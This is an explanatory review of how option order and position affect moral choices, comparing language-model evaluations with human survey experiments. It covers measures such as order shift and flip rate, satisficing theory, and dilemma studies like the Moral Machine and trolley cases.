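# Option-order and position effects in moral choices by language models and human survey respondents

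## What is an option-order effect, and how is its size measured?

An option-order effect is a change in the answers to a closed question caused only by the order in which the possible answers appear. Survey researchers have studied such effects in people for decades. In *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement* (1987), Krosnick and Alwin drew on earlier experiments to propose a psychological theory of the effect, which they tested on a question about parental values in the 1984 General Social Survey. Large language models also show order effects. This is a problem for researchers who treat a model's answers to moral questions as a record of its values, since the order of the options may partly determine those answers.

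Take a police officer who catches a close friend stealing clothes from a big store. The officer can file a report, or can talk to the friend and file nothing. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), wrote this dilemma while building a survey of 28 language models, in which every dilemma appeared in both possible orders:

| | Printing 1 | Printing 2 |
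|---|---|---|
| A | File a report | Talk to the friend, file no report |
| B | Talk to the friend, file no report | File a report |

Both printings have the same officer, friend and two courses of action, but the courses swap places and letters. A respondent who chooses by content and would file the report has to answer A to printing 1 and B to printing 2. A respondent who answers A both times has reported the friend in printing 1 and let the friend off in printing 2.

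*Option order* is the sequence in which the possible answers to a question appear. A *primacy effect* means that respondents choose an option more often when it comes first, and a *recency effect* means that they choose it more often when it comes last. An option's *position* is its place in the list, and its *label* is its identifier, such as A or "Case 1". The swap in the table changes position and label together, so it cannot distinguish a habit of answering A from a habit of choosing the first option. Separating the two requires additional versions of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025) used one such version in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, with "Case 2" printed above "Case 1".

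*Counterbalancing* means presenting every option equally often in every position, so that a bias toward one position cannot favour any particular option. Researchers routinely do this in experiments with people, and Oh and Demberg argue that it is also good practice with language models.

*Scenario order*, by contrast, is the sequence in which separate questions or dilemmas appear, such as whether a survey asks about the shoplifting friend before or after a question on assisted suicide. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that human moral judgments shift with scenario order. It can have an effect only if something carries over from one question to the next, and many model studies prevent this by starting a new conversation for every question. Option order can still have an effect in those studies because it acts within a single question. The two are easy to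 confuse when the options are scenarios. For example, *Do large language models rank moral values?* shows a model two situations and asks which is morally worse. The order of the situations is option order because both belong to one question.

### From next-word probabilities to a choice

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *temperature* setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software picks the most probable token, so the output is nearly the same every time. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the model computed, so if A has a probability of 0.6, it is picked in about six runs out of ten.

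The way to get a model's choice between two courses of action that takes the least computation is the first-token readout, which compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and takes the larger. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The most probable token may not be a label, because the model is about to produce a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A". It may also match a label by accident. If the reply is "A possible answer could be C", the readout mistakes the article "A" for a choice of option A. The paper's remedy is to write the opening of the reply for the model, such as "The correct option is:", so that the next token has to be the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes another fix, which restricts the model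 to tokens that belong to the listed options.

The alternative is to let the model write its reply and then classify the text. Scherrer and colleagues used rules to match replies to actions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models to state a decision in their own words, without lettered options, and had a second model transcribe it. Transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

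The size of the order effect a study reports depends partly on how the study reads the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write, and that it showed a stronger pull toward particular options than the written answers did. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found the written answers more robust. Both papers tested models that are now old, and the gap may well be smaller today, but an order effect measured on first tokens still may not hold for the text a user would read. Whether a study samples the first token or looks up its probability seems to matter less. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on fables, compared the two methods on a small sample and found no significant difference.

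Studies also handle refusals differently. Oh and Demberg dropped replies that chose neither case. Scherrer and colleagues assigned a probability of one half whenever a model gave no valid answer to a given form of a question.

### Order shift and flip rate

The *order shift* is the share of respondents who choose an option when it comes first, minus the share who choose it when it comes last. If 60% choose to file the report when that option comes first and 52% when it comes last, the order shift is +8 percentage points. A positive shift means primacy and a negative shift means recency. When there are only two options, the shift is the same for both. In this example, the other option gets 48% when it comes first and 40% when it comes last, which is also a shift of +8 points.

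The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the same respondent or model picks different content after the options swap places. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) measures it in the simplest way, by asking each item twice with the two options swapped and counting the items on which the chosen content changes. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that a model that answers A under every order has flipped, because A holds different content each time.

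Flip rates also depend on the number of options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), one method's flip rate on a test set called Banking20 rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty. Most moral dilemmas offer two options, so flip rates from tests with many options per question are poor estimates of flip rates on dilemmas.

For a respondent who always answers a given printing in the same way, simple arithmetic connects the two measures. Suppose that in every dilemma one course keeps a moral rule and the other breaks it for a greater good. On a share *f* of the dilemmas the respondent takes whatever comes first, and on a share *r* whatever comes last. On a share *c* the respondent keeps the rule in either order, and on the remainder breaks it in either order. The rule-keeping course then gets *c* + *f* of the choices when it comes first and *c* + *r* when it comes last. So:

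order shift = (*c* + *f*) − (*c* + *r*) = *f* − *r*

flip rate = *f* + *r*

A respondent might answer 100 dilemmas in both orders, choosing the first option both times in 25, the last option both times in 25, the rule-keeping course both times in 30, and the rule-breaking course both times in 20. The rule-keeping course then gets 30 + 25 = 55 choices when it is listed first and 30 + 25 = 55 when it is listed last. The order shift is zero, even though the order determines the answer to half of the dilemmas.

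| Always the first option (*f*) | Always the last option (*r*) | Order shift | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 points | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | +50 points | 50% |
| 29% | 21% | +8 points | 50% |
| 8% | 0% | +8 points | 8% |

The order shift is never larger in size than the flip rate, and the two are equal in size only when every flip goes in the same direction. Both parts can be calculated from these two numbers, with *f* = (flip rate + order shift) / 2 and *r* = (flip rate − order shift) / 2.

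Ok and colleagues proved a general version of this for any number of options. They ask each question once per rotation of its options and measure how unevenly the answers fall across the letters, as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. This equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew, their term for how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall across the letters. (With two options, the standard deviation is half the size of the order shift, and the identity reduces to the subtraction above.) Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, they found pairs of results with similar standard deviations but different flip rates and skews. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same standard deviation, but one had a higher flip rate and the other a higher skew.

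Order effects on individual items can also nearly cancel out in practice. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) scored a test of social bias under three rotations of the options. Using one fixed order instead of all three changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, but responses to 7.8% of items switched between an answer and an abstention when only the positions changed.

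A low flip rate is not good in itself, though. One model in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* flipped on about 1% of items, mostly because it almost always declined to decide.

### When the answers are partly random

The formulas above assume fixed answers. At temperature 1 a model's answers can vary, so Huang uses two probabilities of choosing a given course, *p*₊ when the layout favours it and *p*₋ when the layout favours the alternative. If the layout feature being tested is whether a course is printed first, *p*₊ − *p*₋ is the order shift. *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 estimates the model's *stance*, meaning how strongly it favours one course over the other once the layout's effect has cancelled out. If a model files the report with probability 0.9 when filing comes first and 0.5 when it comes last, its order shift is 0.4, or 40 percentage points, and its stance is 0.4 in favour of filing.

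Temperature zero can exaggerate or hide an order effect because the software always takes the more likely answer. If the probability of choosing an option is 0.52 in one order and 0.48 in the other, the answer flips, although the probability changed by only 4 percentage points. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, the answer stays the same and the item counts as stable, despite a change of 40 points.

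Sampling at temperature 1 creates the opposite problem, because two draws can disagree by chance. A model that files the report with probability 0.6 in both orders has no order effect, but one draw from each order will still differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). A flip rate from single random draws therefore means little without a baseline for how often two draws in the *same* order disagree.

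Asking the same question repeatedly in each order helps measure an order effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked each model each moral question 21 times in one order and 12 times in the other, and reports an order shift of +2.1 points. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were identical, so all order effects and chance variation came from the other 17.3%.

### Why surveys yield a shift and no flip rate

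Survey researchers usually measure order effects with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which random halves of the sample get different forms of a question. *Response order effects in the Youth Tobacco Survey* (Batra, Gray and colleagues, 2014) reports one on a tobacco questionnaire. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) reports the largest collection, 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. It defines the effect as last minus first, the reverse of the order shift, so its average of 2.19 points is a recency effect and corresponds to an order shift of −2.19.

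Respondents are randomly assigned to hear the options in one of two orders, so the two halves of the sample should hold much the same views, and a difference between their answers beyond sampling error is due to the order. Because each person hears only one order, researchers can't observe whether a given person would have answered differently in the other, and the two group percentages don't determine how many people would have.

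Split-ballot results only loosely constrain the flip rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of one half file the report when filing comes first, and 52% of the other half file it when it comes last. At one extreme, 8% of people always take the first option and everyone else answers by content, so the flip rate is 8%. At the other, 48% always take the first option, 40% always take the last, and the remaining 12% file the report in either order. This produces the same results with a flip rate of 88%. Most survey researchers would find the second case absurd, and they are probably right, but the split ballot alone can't rule it out.

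Flips are hard to measure in people, even by asking each person twice. People remember what they said a few minutes ago, and many will repeat it to be consistent, which hides flips. A long gap between the two interviews gives them time to really change their minds, which can be mistaken for an order effect. A model in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier answer, so model studies routinely measure flip rates.

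A model's flip rate is usually calculated across many dilemmas put to one model, while a survey's order shift is calculated across many people who answered one question. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly. A model that flips on 30% of dilemmas is not necessarily more sensitive to order than survey respondents whose answers shift by 2 percentage points. If the model always chose the first option in 16% of the dilemmas and always chose the last in 14%, its order shift would also be 2 points.

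## How much does option order change people's survey answers, and why?

When an interviewer reads out two options over the telephone, people choose the second about 2 percentage points more often, on average, than they would if it came first. When a long list is printed on a card, the options near the top can gain instead, and by much more. The leading explanation for both patterns is *satisficing*, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing accounts for much of the evidence on questions like these, but it explains results from rating scales less well.

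### Two options over the telephone

Holbrook and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from 149 telephone surveys that Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options with no natural order, such as whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country. The experiments averaged 853 respondents each. There were 152 questions about elections and candidates, 98 about scandals around President Clinton, and only six about the death penalty, so this is mostly evidence about political opinions and provides little direct evidence about moral dilemmas.

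The order shift of −2.19 points is an average, and individual experiments varied:

| Result | Share of the 548 experiments |
|---|---|
| Significant recency | 19.2% |
| Recency, not significant | 42.7% |
| No difference | 1.1% |
| Primacy, not significant | 35.2% |
| Significant primacy | 1.8% |

A result is "significant" here if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Order may also have affected answers to the other 79% of questions, since most of these experiments were too small to detect a shift of 2 points. With 853 people in two equal groups and opinion evenly divided, a difference has to reach about 7 points to pass the usual two-sided test.

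The few significant primacy effects may all be due to chance. If order had no effect on any question, about 2.5% of experiments would still show significant primacy on that test, which is more than the 1.8% observed. Significant recency appeared in 19.2% of experiments, far more than chance would produce.

### How satisficing leads to an order effect

Answering a question carefully takes effort. A person has to interpret it, recall relevant information, combine that information into a judgment, and match the judgment to one of the options. Respondents lose nothing by answering hastily. Krosnick and Alwin therefore applied the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people usually look for solutions that are good enough.

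In the mild form of satisficing, people still go through all four steps but take two shortcuts. They look mainly for reasons in favour of the option they are considering, and they stop once they find an acceptable option. When a question has more than one acceptable option, as many do, the one a person considers first has an advantage. Which option that is depends on whether the person is reading or listening.

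Someone reading the question about unemployment and crime on a page sees "unemployment" first. They might remember a local factory that closed and tick that box after barely glancing at "crime". Even someone who reads both options may think less about the second because the first is still on their mind. The theory therefore predicts primacy for options on a page.

When a telephone interviewer asks about "unemployment or crime", the respondent has hardly started thinking about unemployment before hearing the second option. The interviewer then waits for an answer, so the respondent can think about crime without interruption. Crime is also freshest in memory. The theory therefore predicts that people will favor later options when the options are read aloud (a recency effect).

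It also predicts that the effect will be larger when people take more shortcuts, which they should do when a question is hard, when they are less practised at this kind of thinking, and when they have lost interest.

### Which telephone questions shift most

Most of the Gallup results fit these predictions. Holbrook and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each question feature relates to the size of the order effect, holding the other features constant. The table reverses the sign of their estimates to match the order shift, so a negative number means more recency.

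| Feature of the question | Change in order shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Wording harder by a tenth of the difficulty index | −1.8 |
| Options are full sentences instead of single words | −1.9 |
| Options are phrases instead of single words | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Options are opposites, such as "friendly" or "not friendly" | +0.9 (borderline) |
| Ten more questions earlier in the interview | −0.3 |
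| Opening sounds like a complete question | +1.5 |

The difficulty index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word. Together, the features account for 17% of the variation between experiments. Much of the remaining variation must be sampling error, because the experiments were too small to measure an effect of this size precisely.

Education made a large difference to the order shift, which was −2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, −2.62 among those who had finished but had not gone to college, and −0.57 among those with at least some college. Harder wording increased recency steeply in the two less educated groups and had almost no effect in the college group. This is some of the paper's best evidence for satisficing, because the theory predicts that difficulty matters most to people who already find such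 questions hard.

The effect of earlier questions looks like fatigue, and it appears only in longer interviews. Among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, a question's place in the interview was not significantly related to its order effect.

Recency also depended on the wording just before the options. It was strongest when questions opened with a phrase such as "Which of the following", so that people knew to wait for the options. It was nearly absent when they opened with what sounds like a complete question, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" With that kind of opening, some people will have an answer in mind before they hear either option, and can take the first one that matches it. A third form, "Do you think that President Bill Clinton is trustworthy or dangerous?", did not differ significantly from "Which of the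 following".

Holbrook and colleagues suspected that interviewers pause after a complete-sounding opening, which gives people time to start thinking. In recordings of 71 interviews, interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after such an opening and 0.32 seconds between the two options of a question in the third form. The difference was only borderline significant and came from one question of each kind, so it only weakly supports their idea.

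A small order shift also doesn't show that people answered these questions more carefully. Holbrook and colleagues point out that an opening that sounds complete might lead some satisficers to choose the first option and others the last. The two groups would cancel out, giving a zero order shift with a high flip rate.

### Thirteen qualities on a printed card

Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for printed options with a question about values. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. The analysis covers 905 people who saw the list in its standard order and 446 who saw it in reverse.

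Seven qualities shifted significantly, and all seven did better nearer the top:

| Quality | Places on the two cards | Chosen when nearer the top | Chosen when nearer the bottom | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 3rd and 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% | +17.3 |
| Has good manners | 1st and 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% | +16.3 |
| Is considerate of others | 3rd and 11th | 39.5% | 24.9% | +14.6 |
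| Is a good student | 1st and 13th | 16.4% | 6.5% | +9.9 |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 2nd and 12th | 24.9% | 17.9% | +7.0 |
| Obeys parents | 5th and 9th | 36.8% | 30.7% | +6.1 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2nd and 12th | 19.1% | 14.6% | +4.5 |

Only good manners and being a good student moved between the first and last positions on the card, so only their differences are strictly order shifts. In respondents' choices, good manners ranked fifth among the 13 qualities with one card and eleventh with the other. Honesty ranked first with both, but its share fell from about two-thirds to under half.

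As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. All six qualities at the two ends of the list shifted significantly in this group, but only one did among people with some college education and high vocabulary scores.

The experiment's cards were not assigned fully at random, and people who saw the standard list were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

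When the same people then named the three *least* important qualities, order hardly mattered, and only good manners shifted significantly. This also fits satisficing, because the task was easier once people knew the list and had already removed three qualities from it.

An order effect of this size does less damage to a study of values than one might expect, at least for some purposes. Earlier research had found that answers to this question mostly reflect one underlying contrast, between people who value self-direction in children and people who value conformity. Krosnick and Alwin found the same contrast with both cards, and each quality was related to it in the same way. Order changed the share of people choosing a quality without changing what the choice revealed about their values. Income was the one possible exception. People with higher incomes leaned towards self-direction on both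 cards, but the correlation was 0.46 with the reversed card and 0.27 with the standard one, a difference on the edge of significance.

The order effect was 17 points with the printed card and 2 points on the telephone, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that print produces larger order effects than speech. People chose three of 13 options on the card, while the telephone questions had only two options. Krosnick and Alwin expected primacy to be more common with long lists, because a reader is more likely to meet several acceptable options before the end. A moral dilemma shown on a screen with two courses of action shares its printed format with the card and its number of options with the telephone questions. Neither study shows how large the order effect would be in that case.

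### Rating scales

Much of the recent research uses rating scales, with options ordered from, for example, "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Researchers can reverse the scale, but the options stay in a logical sequence. Someone who has read "strongly agree" and "agree" can guess the rest and find the right answer without considering every option separately. This alone should make order effects smaller than with unrelated options.

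Changing the order of the options on a rating scale has a small effect on average ratings. Robie, Meade and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*, reviewed ten studies that had varied the order. Seven of them provided a standardized difference (*d*), which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In six of the seven, the average *d* was between 0.04 and 0.18, and by convention anything below 0.2 is small. The other study, which had only 102 participants, had a *d* of 0.66.

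Even the small figures are probably too high. The review averaged absolute values so that shifts in opposite directions would not cancel, but this also makes chance differences look like effects. The study with an average of 0.18 had 436 participants. If they were split into two equal groups and order had no effect, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.08.

Robie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 1,198 students completed a 60-item personality questionnaire online. One group saw scales running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and another saw the reverse. A third group saw scales whose direction varied at random from item to item, and a fourth saw the five options in a completely random order. Option order had little or no effect on the answers. Only the group that saw the completely random order differed from the others, and it did so on several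 measures of careless responding.

Mackinnon and Wang (2020), in *Response-Order Effects for Self-report Questionnaires*, gave 82 items on well-being and perfectionism to 774 participants, most of them students. They found primacy effects but considered them too small to matter much in practice. However, most of this research relies on students, and the Gallup results suggest that educated people are the least affected by order.

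Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, used a better sample of 3,007 members of a Dutch panel drawn from the population register, who answered 15 questions online about mindfulness and political efficacy. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.567 when the response scale began at the high or positive end and 0.551 when it began at the low or negative end. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, about a tenth of one step on a seven-point scale. It appeared with seven-point scales but not with five-point scales, though a second round a month later did not confirm that distinction.

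In the second round, half of the panel saw the scales in the opposite direction. This design is rare in survey research, and it let Yan and colleagues estimate how much of the variation between people's answers came from scale direction rather than their opinions. The estimate was about 9% for mindfulness and 3% for political efficacy. These shares seem large for an average shift of 0.016, perhaps because people react to scale direction in different ways that partly cancel out in the average.

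Option order has small effects on answers to rating scales, but their direction is fairly consistent. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* (Smyth, Israel and colleagues, 2019) reviewed earlier studies, some of which found no effect, while others found one on only 30% to 50% of their questions. Where the effect was significant, answers were more positive when the positive end of the scale came first.

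### What people look at

Researchers long took primacy as a sign that people stop reading after the first few options. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008) argued in *Eye-Tracking Data* that nobody had checked this, so they recorded people's eye movements during a web survey. People looked at the beginning of the list more often and for longer.

Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, found much the same with 84 participants and six-point agreement scales when the options ran down the screen. In one group, people looked at the top three options an average of 2.97 times and the bottom three 1.52 times. Most people never looked at the last option. When the options ran from left to right, people gave the two halves of the scale about equal attention.

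Participants who spent longer on the first half of a scale were also more likely to choose an answer from it. Höhne and Lenzner interpret this as support for satisficing, but people may look longer at an option because they have already decided to choose it. The experiment was also too small to establish an order effect on the answers themselves, which by the researchers' own calculation would have required about 250 people per group. Skipping the end of an agreement scale is sensible if people can guess what is there. These recordings do not show that people skip the second of two unrelated options, which would be a much more serious shortcut.

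People can also read meaning into an option's position. Those who read from left to right and top to bottom expect the first option to be one end of a scale and the rest to follow in sequence. Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First* by putting the options of a rating scale out of sequence, and found that reading them took more visual effort. In an earlier web experiment that they replicated, more people chose "it depends" when it was in the middle of the scale than when it was at either end. If people use an option's position to interpret it, order can change their answers even when they read everything carefully.

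### Where satisficing falls short

Rating scales in telephone surveys are the clearest problem for satisficing, which predicts recency when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Yan and colleagues note that rating scales produce primacy in telephone surveys and face-to-face interviews as well as on paper and on screens. They describe an alternative, *anchoring and adjustment*, in which people start from the beginning of the scale and move along it until an answer seems acceptable. People tend to stop too soon, so their answers stay close to the start whether they heard the scale or read it. This explains the telephone results, but it applies only when the options form a sequence, which options like "unemployment" and "crime" do not.

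Another difficulty is that careful people show the effect too. Keusch and Yan (2018), in *Is satisficing responsible for response order effects in rating scale questions?*, used data from five experiments and found that scale direction had a stronger effect on people who rushed through the survey, but also affected those who did not rush and people at low risk of satisficing in general. Shortcuts seem to increase the effect but not to be its only cause. Mackinnon and Wang found no sign that the effect depended on cognitive ability, which they estimated from how well people could tell real names and terms from invented ones. This is weaker evidence, because the effect in their study was so small that there was little for ability to change.

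The evidence on age is mixed. Working memory declines in old age, so older people should show larger order effects, and Knäuper (2007) describes an earlier reanalysis of survey experiments that found this, especially over the telephone. In the Gallup data, however, the order shift was about the same among people aged 65 and over (−2.07 points) as among younger people (−2.21 points). Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the earlier result was due to education, because it came from surveys in the 1970s, when older Americans had noticeably less schooling than younger ones. That gap had since narrowed. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why weaker working memory did not matter in the later surveys. Harder wording did increase recency more among older people, so age may matter only when a question is demanding.

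Höhne and Lenzner list two further results that are hard to reconcile with the theory. Order effects also occur in short, simple questions, and one study found that they were largely unrelated to how much a person cared about the issue. If people take shortcuts because they lack motivation, those who care more about the issue should be less affected.

Memory can explain at most part of the effect. If people who hear a long list forget the early options and choose from those they remember, that would produce recency in telephone surveys. But it can't produce primacy on a printed card, where respondents don't have to remember the options. It also seems a poor explanation for order effects in a choice between "trustworthy" and "dangerous". Memory probably adds to recency when the options are long sentences, and satisficing theory already includes it as a contributing factor.

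People may also judge an option partly by contrast with the one before it, so that a fairly good option looks worse after an excellent one. Krosnick and Alwin suggest a similar effect, in which early options set the standard for judging later ones. The effect of an option's position would then depend on which options surround it. Reversing a list changes both an option's position and the options that precede it, so an experiment with only two orders of a long list cannot separate position effects from contrast effects.

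The most developed rival is the cognitive elaboration model of Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. It agrees with satisficing theory that people think more about early options in print and about late options in speech. But it drops the assumption that they think mainly of reasons *in favour*. Extra thought helps an option that seems plausible and hurts one that does not:

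| | Thoughts about the options are mostly favourable | Thoughts about the options are mostly unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Options in print | Primacy | Recency |
| Options read aloud | Recency | Primacy |

For most of the questions above, the two theories make the same prediction. Honesty and good manners are attractive qualities, so thinking about them longer should make people more likely to choose them. The predictions differ when every option is unattractive, as in many moral dilemmas. Someone who reads a dilemma on a screen and thinks hardest about the first course of action may mostly find reasons to reject it. The elaboration model then predicts recency for written questions, while satisficing still predicts primacy.

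## Do people's moral choices depend on which option comes first?

Option order may slightly affect people's moral choices, but there is little direct evidence. Researchers who study moral dilemmas often randomise which answer appears on which side, but don't report whether the position made a difference. The best-known order effects in moral psychology are of a different kind, in which judging one case changes how people judge the next.

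Ordinary survey questions, such as the one about good manners, can't show whether satisficing theory or the elaboration model is right about dilemmas whose options are all unattractive. The six death-penalty experiments in the Gallup collection don't help much either. If they were of average size, their mean order shift would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, too large to distinguish a shift of 2 points from none.

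### Studies that randomised the sides

Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, ran three experiments with 449 participants in total. People read dilemmas such as whether to swerve into an old lady to avoid hitting a mother and child, and clicked "yes" or "no". Half of the dilemmas set a harmful act against a greater benefit, and people accepted the harm in 53% to 60% of these. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see "yes" on the left or on the right throughout. This design can separate the effect of position from an inclination to say yes, but the researchers used it only as a precaution, and their results don't compare the two layouts.

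Even if they had made the comparison, it could only have revealed a fairly large effect. In the biggest experiment, with 300 participants, the two groups' acceptance rates would have had to differ by 5 or 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, asked 80 students about moral statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable". The students heard each statement over headphones, then clicked one of two written answers in the top corners of a screen. The researchers chose 36 moral statements on which opinion was almost evenly divided, which should make it easier for position to affect the choice. They too randomised which side each answer appeared on, and did not report whether students chose the left or the right answer more often.

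The study was designed to test whether slowing the mouse cursor could influence people's answers. For each question, the software picked one answer at random and slowed the cursor whenever it moved away from that answer. No participant reported noticing this. People chose the favoured answer to 51.06% of the moral questions, so favouring an answer rather than its rival raised its share by about 2.1 points. Across all questions, moral and non-moral, the effect was only just significant. It would be a little surprising if an answer's place on the screen mattered far more than this, but the two effects are only loosely comparable, because the order of the options can change what people think about, whereas the slowed cursor mainly changes how long it takes to reach an answer.

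The timing of a decision can also affect which option people choose. Falandays and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pärnamets and colleagues, who tracked people's eyes as they considered two answers to a moral question. The computer selected one answer at random, waited until the person had looked at it for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250, and then prompted them to decide. People chose the randomly selected answer 54% of the time, including trials in which they never looked at both answers for long enough. A replication with evenly balanced moral questions found 52%. Since people tend to look longer at options near the top of a list, attention might produce a small primacy effect in moral choices, but these experiments did not test that.

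### What the Moral Machine's side check can detect

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions collected there. Each scenario had two possible outcomes, and the site randomised which one appeared on the left. Phone users could see only one outcome at a time, so they always saw one before the other.

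Awad and colleagues did check whether sides mattered. They estimated how much each attribute, such as age, changed a group's chance of being spared, once for outcomes on the left (or shown first on a phone) and once for the others. The two sets of estimates were very similar. However, this check can't detect a general preference for one side, as an invented example shows:

| | Chosen when on the left | Chosen when on the right |
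|---|---|---|
| Outcome that spares the young | 80% | 70% |
| Outcome that spares the old | 30% | 20% |
| Effect of age | 50 points | 50 points |

If the outcome that spares the young gets 80% of the choices when it is on the left and 70% when it is on the right, the outcome that spares the old gets 20% on the right and 30% on the left. Each outcome does 10 points better on the left, but the effect of age is 50 points on both sides, close to the 49 points in the real data. The left and right estimates would match whatever the percentages were, because every scenario about age sets younger characters against older ones. Any difference between them would have to come from details such as how the analysis weights the scenarios.

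The share of all decisions that went to the left-hand outcome would be more useful. In the example it is 55%, and the order shift is twice its distance from 50%. Awad and colleagues released the data behind their analysis, so this share should be easy to calculate. With almost 40 million decisions, even a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point should be detectable.

### First Is Best

Carney and Banaji (2012) measured the effect of order directly in *First Is Best*, but only one of their three experiments involved anything like a moral choice.

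In the first experiment, 123 people saw two salesmen, two saleswomen and two teams. They saw the members of each pair one at a time, for 30 seconds each, in random order. They then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort names or pictures together with words. If someone sorts faster when "better" is paired with "Lisa" than with "Lori", they are assumed to have an automatic preference for Lisa. The test showed a preference for whichever person or team came first, a moderate effect by the usual conventions (*r* = .38). But order had no detectable effect on how participants rated the options (*p* = .78). Surveys and dilemma studies also record what people say, so the ratings are a better guide than the test to likely order effects in those studies.

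In the second experiment, 207 people at a Boston train station chose between two similar pieces of bubble gum, which an experimenter had placed on a clipboard one after the other. Among those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, an order shift of +24 points. Among those told to think about it, 51% did, a shift of +2 points.

Carney and Banaji conclude that people favour the first option when they choose automatically and that deliberation can override this. That may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They tested each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed. With 113 people in the hurried group and 94 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The estimate for the unhurried group is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −18 to +22 points. It is compatible with no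 effect, the small recency effect found in telephone surveys, or a large effect in either direction.

Carney and Banaji's third experiment is the closest to a moral dilemma. Thirty-one people saw photographs of two men convicted of the same violent crimes and had to judge who should stay in jail and who should get parole. The experiment tested whether coming first makes an option more attractive or only strengthens the reaction people would have had anyway, in which case they should have been harsher towards the first man. Instead, they associated him more readily with being "better for parole" (*r* = .36, *p* < .05). Their stated preferences also favoured the first man, but not significantly, and 31 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

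This result is at most weak evidence against the elaboration model, in which extra thought about an unattractive option makes people like it less, because these participants had almost nothing to think about. The two men were the same age, had committed the same crimes, wore the same prison clothes and had equally neutral expressions. In the shoplifting dilemma, by contrast, there are reasons for and against reporting the friend. The experiment shows that people can automatically prefer the first of two nearly identical and unattractive options, but not that order would change a considered moral choice.

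### When one case changes the verdict on the next

Scenario order has received much more attention, mostly in experiments on trolley problems. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley, but far fewer accept pushing the person.

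Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed experiments that Petrinovich and O'Neill had published in 1996. In one of them, people rated their agreement with the proposed action on a scale from −5 to +5. The switch case averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases, in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person by scanning their brain or removing their organs. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed with the order. In another experiment, order affected ratings of the switch case and a similar case with a button, but not ratings of the footbridge case.

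Wiegmann and colleagues report that Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found the same asymmetry in 2008. In that study, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, and 78% did after judging the footbridge case. In the footbridge case, 46% accepted pushing in one order and 48% in the other.

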